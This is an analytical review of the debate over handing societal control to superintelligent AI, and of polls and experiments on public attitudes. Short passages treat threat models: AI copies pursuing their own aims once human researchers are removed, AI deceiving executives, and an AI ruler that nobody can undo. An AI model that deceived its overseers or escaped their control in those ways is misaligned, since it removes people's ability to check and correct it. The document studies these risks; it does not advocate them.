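People can't verify the benevolence of human rulers either. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US constitution, wrote in 1788 that if angels governed people, governments would need no controls. Since they don't, constitutions divide power between institutions and make rulers face elections. This tradition counts against making any ruler permanent, whether human or AI, but not against every role for AI in government. A limited role that people could end would be much easier to defend than the God version.

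But a right to end the arrangement protects people only if the AI respects it, and voters could do little to remove a superintelligence that ran the army and the power grid. Even the milder versions could require people to trust the AI completely, depending on what they let it run. Nobody could justify that much trust on present evidence, so Teslo has the stronger argument about the God version. But her objections don't show how people could stay in charge of superintelligence, which is the problem that leads many reluctant supporters to favor handover.

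### Who supports it, and who denies it

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of people in the AI safety community outside the AI companies support some form of handover, and that the share is higher among the companies' core staff. Teslo based this on her impressions, not a survey, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay. She also warns that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society.

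Prominent figures at the companies have rejected the idea of handing control to AI. Barak wants people to stay in control, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, disowned the "silent consensus" for handover that the writer Dean Ball had described. In late November Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding such a view.

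Mowshowitz thinks the Axios report was uncharitable, since anyone who lets AI write code lets it make some decisions, and he suspects the criticism came largely from OpenAI, a competitor. He found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest thing to an exception was an Anthropic slide from 2023, which Zhou quotes as envisioning "utopia ruled by God in a box". Connor Williams (2026) doubts the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. He thinks Amodei's writing supports the inference, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh notes that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

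Outsiders can't know what an executive privately hopes for, but they can ask what the company would do instead of handing control to AI. Mowshowitz says most AI companies know handover is unpopular but have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about doing something democratic. If he is right, the denials are sincere but give little reassurance, because a company could oppose handover and still drift into it by automating one task after another.

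### Does talk of superintelligence hide human power?

Some critics think the dispute distracts from the people who already hold power over AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that warnings about godlike machines are "a strategy for power". He thinks executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it. In his account, investors then value these executives' companies as makers of humanity's last invention, and governments worry about future machines instead of warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already controls.

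O'Sullivan's best example is the brief dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. The board had the legal right to dismiss him and did so because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board, which OpenAI had set up to put humanity's interests above investors', could not enforce its most important decision.

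He also describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which people repeat that superintelligence is coming until nobody asks whether to build it. Teslo's experience supports this. The employee she quotes believed that nobody could stop superintelligence, and she told a New York Times reporter that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. This describes competitive pressure rather than real inevitability, since these companies' staff would welcome a rule that bound their competitors too.

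Other parts of the essay are less convincing. O'Sullivan is right that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the 1950s, but AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the subject is no longer just speculation. He also writes that all this is "really" about profit. Teslo, who is just as critical of the industry, insists that the beliefs are sincere and not "marketing hype". O'Sullivan doesn't need the claim about motives, because a sincere belief can still be very convenient for the company whose staff hold it.

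Fear of catastrophe has not reliably spared companies from regulation either. A 2023 US executive order placed its firmest obligations on the developers of the largest models, which were the most powerful companies in the industry. O'Sullivan complains about that focus. California's bill SB 1047, which a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk helped draft, would have required safety tests and made companies liable. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

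There is better evidence that research on catastrophic risk has neglected human power. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. But the review leaves out much of the debate, because the field is dominated by blogs, books and commentaries, as the researchers acknowledge. Their search, run in September 2024, also predates the main work on gradual disempowerment, which is largely about institutions and power.

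### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that AI has no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence, and that calling it superhuman teaches people to see these as unimportant. She agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure is dangerous and needs much better regulation.

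Her argument doesn't show that people will keep control of AI, because a system could outperform experts at running companies or armies without any inner life, just as a chess program wins without feeling anything. She is also more confident that AI is "dark inside" than the evidence justifies, since scientists have no agreed test for consciousness.

But Vallor's point matters a great deal for handover, because the case for it relies on AI making better decisions than people. An AI might predict more accurately than any councillor which families will become homeless next winter. That wouldn't by itself make it better at deciding whether young families or the elderly should come first, which depends on what the townspeople owe one another. To trust it with that decision, people would need some other reason to trust its values. If Vallor is right about consciousness, the case for successionism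 is even weaker, because a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would contain nobody it could be good for.

### How a few people in charge can lead to none

People who fear the power of AI companies and people who fear losing control of AI often treat each other as rivals for attention. Both outcomes are possible, and each can make the other more likely.

At an AI company with 1,000 researchers, any of them can object, resign or call a journalist if executives plan something dangerous or illegal. If the company replaces them all with AI directed by its 20 executives, those executives gain far more power because they have no staff to persuade. But 20 people can't check what thousands of AI copies produce each day, and if the copies began to pursue aims of their own, the researchers who might have noticed would be gone. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has warned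 about such handoffs inside AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo wants governments to receive regular figures on how much of AI development the companies have automated.

Fear of losing control can also concentrate power. A president who believed that a rival country's AI might escape could demand secrecy and emergency powers, and move all advanced research into one government project. Fewer outsiders could then find the project's mistakes. O'Sullivan's complaint about companies applies here on a larger scale, and it can be valid even when the danger is real.

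Independent inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a rule that several institutions must approve major decisions would reduce both risks, making it harder for executives to abuse AI and for AI to deceive executives. Other measures involve a trade-off. Limiting the most capable systems to a few licensed developers makes those systems easier to watch, but gives the developers more power. Letting anyone download the systems spreads the power, but nobody can then recall a dangerous one. A policy designed for only one of these risks will tend to handle this trade-off badly.

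### Questions to ask about any proposed future

Citizens can judge each of these futures without predicting which will happen, by asking who decides, who can object, who can leave and what people can undo.

| | An elected government | A few AI companies | One AI, permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Politicians whom voters can remove | Executives and large investors | The AI |
| Who can object? | Anyone, through courts, the press and elections | Customers, staff and regulators, while the companies still need them | Anyone, but only if the AI listens |
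| Who can leave? | People whom another country will admit | Customers who have another supplier | Nobody |
| What can people undo? | Most laws, after an election | Contracts, if someone else can do the work | Only what the AI agrees to undo |

Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?* (2026) lists five possible answers to the question in its title: one AI, a few companies, one capital city, two capitals, or billions of people and their AI systems. He prefers the last, which sounds the most democratic. Whether it is depends on who supplies those systems and who can change how they behave. If three companies can alter everyone's assistant overnight, those companies may hold the control.

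An objection matters only if somebody has to respond to it and the person making it doesn't suffer for it. An applicant on the housing list can object in this sense if an official must explain the ranking and has the power to change it. A complaints page would not be enough if the AI system that made the ranking also answered the complaints.

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that people unhappy with an organisation can complain or leave, and that being able to leave often makes their complaints more effective. Within a country, a patient who distrusts an AI-run hospital can refuse it only if another hospital is open and affordable. A reader would judge the handover that ends *AI 2040: Plan A* quite differently if some countries could stay out of it and still be safe.

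To find out what people can undo, it helps to ask who would restore the old arrangement, how long that would take and what it would cost. The answers will change over time. A town might be able to return to human housing officers within a month in 2027, but by 2035 the last person who knew how to run the housing list may have retired.

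## What does the public expect, fear and want?

No country has asked its voters whether AI should take over most work or most major decisions, so opinion polls are the closest substitute. In 2026, American pollsters asked about much more than jobs. Most respondents are worried about AI, want people to stay in charge of it and distrust the companies that make it. It is harder to tell how firmly they hold these views, since few have had reason to think hard about a world run by superintelligence.

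### More worry than enthusiasm

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked for an overall view of AI. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle answer. 55 percent chose harm and 34 percent chose good. Gallup and Bentley University asked a similar question in May but offered a middle answer. Nearly four in ten chose harm, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, and only 9 percent chose good.

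Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, for instance by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Many cheaper polls use online panels that anyone can join, and some members click through the questions without reading them. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked randomly recruited people the same question, 3 percent agreed.

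Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both:

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
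| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all the change in public concern about AI came in the first months after ChatGPT's launch, although AI has since gone from writing passable essays to settling open problems in mathematics. Stable survey results may hide stronger feelings, because someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of people who said AI made them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

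### Fewer jobs, and less control over the ones that remain

In Pew's June survey, 71 percent of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent expected more. These answers don't show how many jobs people expect to be lost, since someone who expects one job in a hundred to go would answer the same way as someone who expects the end of paid work.

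People also seem to expect AI to bring economic growth but not jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported this finding from a survey of more than 7,300 adults that Axios and the polling firm CivicScience ran in October. Korinek and colleagues' survey, which asked about AI's abilities rather than the economy, led to a similar but milder result.

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, published on 13 October 2026, goes furthest beyond the number of jobs, also covering pay and how fulfilling the work would be. In this national survey of adults by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, 83 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, 68 percent expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62 percent expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling.

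Elon's researchers also asked whether workers would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of their jobs, and 65 percent agreed that they would. This shows that most people think work provides more than income, but not that they expect work to become less meaningful, because the question only asked what would happen if it did. In the same survey, 70 percent of people with jobs said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose.

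In the survey's closest measure of human agency, 52 percent of adults agreed that AI's impact will leave most workers with little control over their futures. Workers were more hopeful about themselves. Half were highly confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job, although only 40 percent were as confident that they would control their career path. Many workers apparently expect to keep up with AI without having much say in how it affects their careers.

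### What people fear besides unemployment

One of the largest surveys is the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms from AI on a five-point scale (Anthropic, 2026). Job loss worried the most people (64 percent), followed by cognitive dependency, meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves (56 percent), and misinformation (52 percent).

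Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest point on the scale, so the 64 percent includes people with only mild concern. YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so the survey would not have met Roser's standard. The large sample reduces the error due to chance to 0.6 percentage points, but it can't correct for any differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. The ranking of the fears is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

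Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic concluded that dependency is so far mostly a fear about the future. But the figures could also mean that worried people avoid relying on AI, or that people who have come to depend on it no longer see this as a problem, and a survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

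In the Anthropic survey, three-quarters of respondents said AI was at least as good as people at research. People were more willing to use AI for tasks where they thought it was more capable. Yet even for the tasks they thought AI did best, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs.

Fear of extinction is widespread too, at least when a pollster asks about it directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which gives the widely reported total of 73 percent. The question doesn't measure how likely people think this is. Someone could reasonably be very concerned about even a 1 percent chance of everyone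 dying. Quinnipiac also ran the poll soon after warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news, which may have raised the figure.

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents to the Anthropic survey also worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than about AI "going rogue". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that most Americans also worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. But for many people, keeping AI under human control would not remove their main fear that humans will misuse it.

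### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, conducted from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats said too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure from another September poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

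People who think AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down rather than stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent of respondents chose slowing down, while 30 percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News similarly concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

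Slowing down drew less support when people had to choose between it and other measures. Anthropic asked people to pick the three things that would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Slowing AI development for safety was chosen by 27 percent, while 47 percent chose making AI companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth. Most people may see a slower pace as just one way to make AI safe. Quinnipiac's survey has one of the more useful results because its question mentions a downside. It found 86 percent support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9 percent opposed.

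### Whom people trust to speak about AI

Few institutions have the public's trust on AI. In the Anthropic survey, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how people develop and use AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts got 43 percent, the federal government and international bodies 20 percent each, and state and local government 19 percent. The result for AI companies is more believable because Anthropic has little to gain from publishing it about its own industry.

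Other pollsters found somewhat more trust with different wording. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24 percent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. Gallup and Bentley found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Trust in politicians was no higher. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

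Low public trust in AI companies makes it harder to explain advanced AI to the public, because most of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that sell them. An executive who warns of danger may seem to be advertising a powerful product, and one who offers reassurance has an obvious motive. More people trust independent experts, but still not a majority.

### Americans are not the world

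About one person in 25 lives in the United States, and opinion elsewhere can be quite different. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Part of the difference may come from the samples, because Ipsos interviews people online, and in several poorer countries its respondents are more urban, educated and well-off than the general population.

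A separate Gallup survey points the same way. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, however, frequent AI users tend to worry less. In the Anthropic survey, 54 percent of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use it at all. AI use is therefore unlikely to be what makes people in rich countries fearful. They may have more office jobs to lose, or less reason to expect a big change to make them better off.

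King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* describes a 2026 survey with a general sample of 2,000 people. People in every group feared AI's effects on jobs and society, but they were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs, which is similar to the pattern at Elon.

### Would people want the future that AI companies hope for?

Most of these surveys ask about harms. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that people in the AI industry describe as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the main results:

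| Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

On a world without work, 20 percent were in favour and 15 percent were unsure.

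Teslo reads the poll as "a rejection of AI gone right". She begins with an interview in which Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calmly predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and reliant on welfare, and added that people should be angry with him and other AI developers. Much work on AI safety assumes that the world will be good if it avoids catastrophe. Teslo thinks the poll undermines this assumption, because people sense that the future Lin predicted would take away the leverage they now get from their work and their place in institutions. She sees a case for pausing AI development if developers can't avoid that future at the current pace.

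The results on who makes decisions support her reading best, because other pollsters found much the same with different questions. About eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a government priority. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported an October poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. Respondents may not share a clear idea of what a major decision is, and someone could want humans to make all of them and still be happy for software to route aircraft. But so many similar answers would be unlikely if most people were content for AI to govern.

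### What a world without work leaves out

The result on work is harder to interpret, because the phrase "a world without work" doesn't specify how people would get an income. Most people know life without work as either unemployment, which usually brings poverty and some shame, or retirement, which people have generally earned and often choose. Respondents who pictured unemployment would naturally object, but those who pictured a comfortable early retirement might not.

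An earlier Blue Rose poll asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concluded from it that most people want the dignity and purpose of a paid job even if they don't need one for a sustainable income. Even among younger people and non-voters, fewer than 30 percent thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests. Respondents also preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, although middle-aged people were more evenly split and consistent Democratic voters leaned towards the basic income.

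So the objection isn't only about money, which supports Teslo's argument. In the same poll, a plurality thought every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems, and even more respondents wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Many people who dislike the idea of living on welfare might be more open to living partly on something they owned. They might also accept the three-day week that Tabarrok describes, which would leave everyone with a job.

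People also can't choose the parts of a future separately. In the Anthropic survey, 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, well ahead of anything else. A respondent can reject a world without work in one question and hope for a cure for Alzheimer's in another without saying which matters more. Teslo sensibly limits her conclusion to the social and economic side of the future, but the poll can't show what people would accept in exchange for the medical side. Researchers would have to ask about that trade directly, for example whether people would give up half of all jobs for an end to cancer.

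### Can people judge a life they have never lived?

People are often bad at predicting how a change will affect their happiness. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues found that kidney patients on dialysis were about as happy as healthy people, although healthy people expected them to be much less happy. Respondents who dread a world without work may also underestimate how well they would adapt. But most big lottery winners in Sweden kept working, so many people who could afford to stop don't want to. Those winners live in a country where nearly everyone else has a job, though, and leisure might feel different if everyone had it.

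This doubt applies much less to the question of who decides. A woman who refuses an arranged marriage because she wants to choose for herself still has that reason even if she would have been happy in it. If the 68 percent who want humans to make all major decisions have a similar reason, evidence that people would be content under AI rule would not answer their objection.

### A pollster with a political purpose

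Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (early 2026) found that 57 percent of Americans thought the world was moving too fast for them to keep up and that 79 percent worried the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. Blue Rose works for Democratic campaigns, and its earlier AI research has critics. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the report a messaging document. ITIF is a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, so it has its own interests, but some of its objections are hard to dismiss.

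In one question, people had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Few people would pick the second, and the choices did not include a policy that helped both. The report also includes a test of a campaign advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

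ITIF is less persuasive when it argues that Blue Rose should have led with the finding that 44 percent of people were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic, which it says reflects what the public really thinks. All five surveys Roser compared found more negative views than positive ones, so that near tie is the unusual result. The November poll deserves the same scrutiny as the earlier report, but not automatic dismissal, particularly where independent pollsters agree with it.

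### Opinions formed on the spot

People will usually answer a pollster's question even if they have never considered it. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. Many guessed what the act might be about and answered from their general attitude to government, so they weren't necessarily lying.

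Questions about superintelligence may work in a similar way, with people drawing on films or their feelings about technology companies. Some of the November results suggest this. Two-thirds viewed an AI-run future negatively, but only 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, which is nearly the same thing. While 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing, only 45 percent wanted no superintelligent agents to exist. At least 13 percent of respondents would stop AI's progress without ruling out superintelligence, which nobody could build if the button worked. They may have had reasons, such as fear of the near future, but firm opinions would probably be more consistent. The button also offers no middle course, which may be why nearly twice as many people chose it as chose Quinnipiac's option to stop.

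Vague terms also make survey answers hard to interpret. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, found that 49 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five. One respondent might have imagined an AI that could do the work of a good tax adviser, and another an AI scientist that could cure cancer.

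### Agreement with whatever the pollster proposes

Many people tend to agree with a statement that sounds reasonable, especially if they have no strong view. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. When they asked a similar sample whether social conditions were more to blame, 57 percent agreed, so at least some people would have agreed with either statement.

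This makes it risky to rely heavily on responses to a single statement. In the Elon survey, 60 percent agreed that workers must adapt themselves and not expect outside help, and 59 percent agreed that society should widely share the wealth AI generates. Someone can believe both, but a politician could quote the first result to support cutting retraining schemes or the second to support taxing AI companies. A forced choice, such as Quinnipiac's between human misuse and autonomous AI, reduces this problem because respondents can't agree with both options.

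### A worry that may not decide a vote

People can be very concerned about an issue and still care more about others. AP-NORC asked people to rate several government aims for AI, and they could rate every aim extremely important. About eight in ten gave one of the top two ratings both to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control. Governments sometimes have to choose between such aims, and these ratings don't show which aim people would give up.

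People also worry about dangers older than AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey of 1,128 adult citizens, 55 percent named nuclear war among the three most likely causes of human extinction and 34 percent named climate change. Many of the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI and human survival probably worry at least as much about other dangers, and more often about the price of food. Their concern about AI is real, but a politician who ignored it might not lose their votes.

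### Polls that include the other side's arguments

One remedy is to show people arguments for and against a proposal before asking what they think. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by CSAIP, a policy group that works with Blue Rose, describes a survey that tested 79 economic policies this way, from taxes on AI to insurance against lower wages. CSAIP also compares the policies with one another, on the principle that "all popularity is relative". Support of 60 percent for a tax on AI, for example, would be relatively weak if most of the other 78 policies had more. CSAIP doesn't endorse policies on popularity alone, since a popular policy may not work.

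The method's results depend on who writes the arguments. A pollster who wanted a policy to win could write a strong case for it and a weak one against it. This risk matters for Blue Rose because of its clients. The University of Maryland addresses it by having experts from each side review the briefings and arguments in its surveys.

Respondents still tend to find most arguments convincing. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal to test AI programs before anyone could use them for decisions that significantly affect people. Large majorities found the arguments in favour convincing, but smaller majorities also found four of the five arguments against it convincing. A campaign group on either side could therefore have reported a majority by asking only about its own arguments. Respondents' final answer on the proposal is more informative because they gave it after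 weighing both sides.

The University of Maryland used this approach to ask about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. After reading arguments on both sides, 74 percent of respondents wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning their development, with an international agency to enforce it. Support had fallen from 81 percent in 2024 and was almost equal among Republicans and Democrats. These respondents had read the case for such weapons before answering, so their answers are better evidence that people want humans to stay in control than quick reactions to the word "superintelligence" are.

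## What helps people understand advanced AI when it is tested?

People who read arguments about autonomous weapons may change their answer to a pollster without learning much about the weapons. Explaining AI to someone can have at least three results, which reports on the research often run together as "understanding":

- The person knows more, and can describe how a system works or why its developers can't fully predict it.
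- The person worries more, or less.
- The person can reason about a choice, such as whether to accept a system and on what conditions.

For example, three residents attend a talk about their town's AI housing system. Afterwards, one can explain how it ranks applicants. Another is frightened but can't say of what. The third has worked out that the council should keep the system only if it can still manage the housing list by hand. Most experiments would detect only the second resident's fear, because a single question can measure worry. Testing knowledge requires questions with agreed answers, and experts agree on few facts about superintelligence.

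### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used surveys to compare the audience's opinions before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

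The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved up a whole band, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, which sounds more dramatic, but 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
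|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The surveys measured worry and confidence but did not test knowledge. Newcomers gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right. Asking the audience to state the best objection to Soares's argument would have helped distinguish learning from persuasion.

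The people who chose to spend an evening at a talk with that title were also unusual. Before it began, 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and people who were unmoved by the talk may have been less likely to complete the second.

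There was no control group either. News is unlikely to explain a change of opinion within about an hour, but a wish to agree with the speaker might, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. A similar evening with a speaker who thinks the risk is small would be a useful comparison. If newcomers moved just as far the other way, that would suggest the Harvard result owed more to a good speaker than to a strong argument.

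### Does it matter if a writer says that AI "thinks"?

Critics often object when writing about AI uses words such as "thinks" and "decides", which they believe make the technology seem more capable or more threatening than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Their analysis covers 815 people, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that pick the next video or product, in a humanlike or a plain version assigned at random. Where the humanlike version about language models has "how they think and make the decisions they do" as the thing nobody fully understands, the plain version has "the mechanisms behind them".

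Participants gave their views before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group changed on 13 measures. They used Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that something has no effect.

When the results for both technologies were combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference. These included whether humans might lose control of AI and whether it would replace human workers. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible. Reading about machines that "want" things for years could also affect people's views, even if a single sitting doesn't.

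Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including one that compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on AI replacing human work hardly changed, and the result on loss of control was again inconclusive. A frightening text can apparently lower people's opinion of AI without convincing them of the danger it describes.

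The questionnaire may partly explain these results. Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If some statements were harder to accept than others, that could have hidden a real change. Differences between the questions could also explain some of the apparent loss of confidence in safety testing. The comparison of humanlike and plain wording doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions at each stage.

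The researchers also gave participants a reading test but used it only to exclude people who had not read carefully, so the experiment shows what people believed afterwards, not which version taught them more. It suggests that when explaining the loss of control, choosing the right facts matters more than removing every humanlike verb.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

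Another common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

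The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than extinction. The exception was the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

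*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as settling whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about bias. They do go a long way towards settling this for individuals, at least for a few minutes. But measuring individual worry can't show whether extinction crowds out bias in parliament or in newspapers, where debating time and front-page space are limited.

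### How people picture AI

Anyone explaining AI also has to deal with the ideas people already have about it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with people who work in AI, about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. Half the interviews took place in 2021, before ChatGPT's launch, and half in 2023, after it.

The interviewees had four main difficulties. The field moved too fast for them, and one policy specialist admitted to "difficulty thinking beyond the weekend". They struggled to explain their work to people with different backgrounds, so one data scientist let his family believe he did something like software engineering. They disagreed about whom to blame when AI does harm, and many blamed the data, which can't be held accountable. They also found it hard to weigh goals against each other, such as privacy against a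 more personal service, and some denied that such goals conflict. If professionals find AI this hard to think about, laypeople probably do too, although the interviews can't show that.

People cope by simplifying. Researchers who study how humans work with machines treat the AI's autonomy and the person's involvement as separate matters, which gives four possible roles:

| | Person little involved | Person closely involved |
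|---|---|---|
| AI has little autonomy | Tool | Servant |
| AI has a lot of autonomy | Assistant | Mediator |

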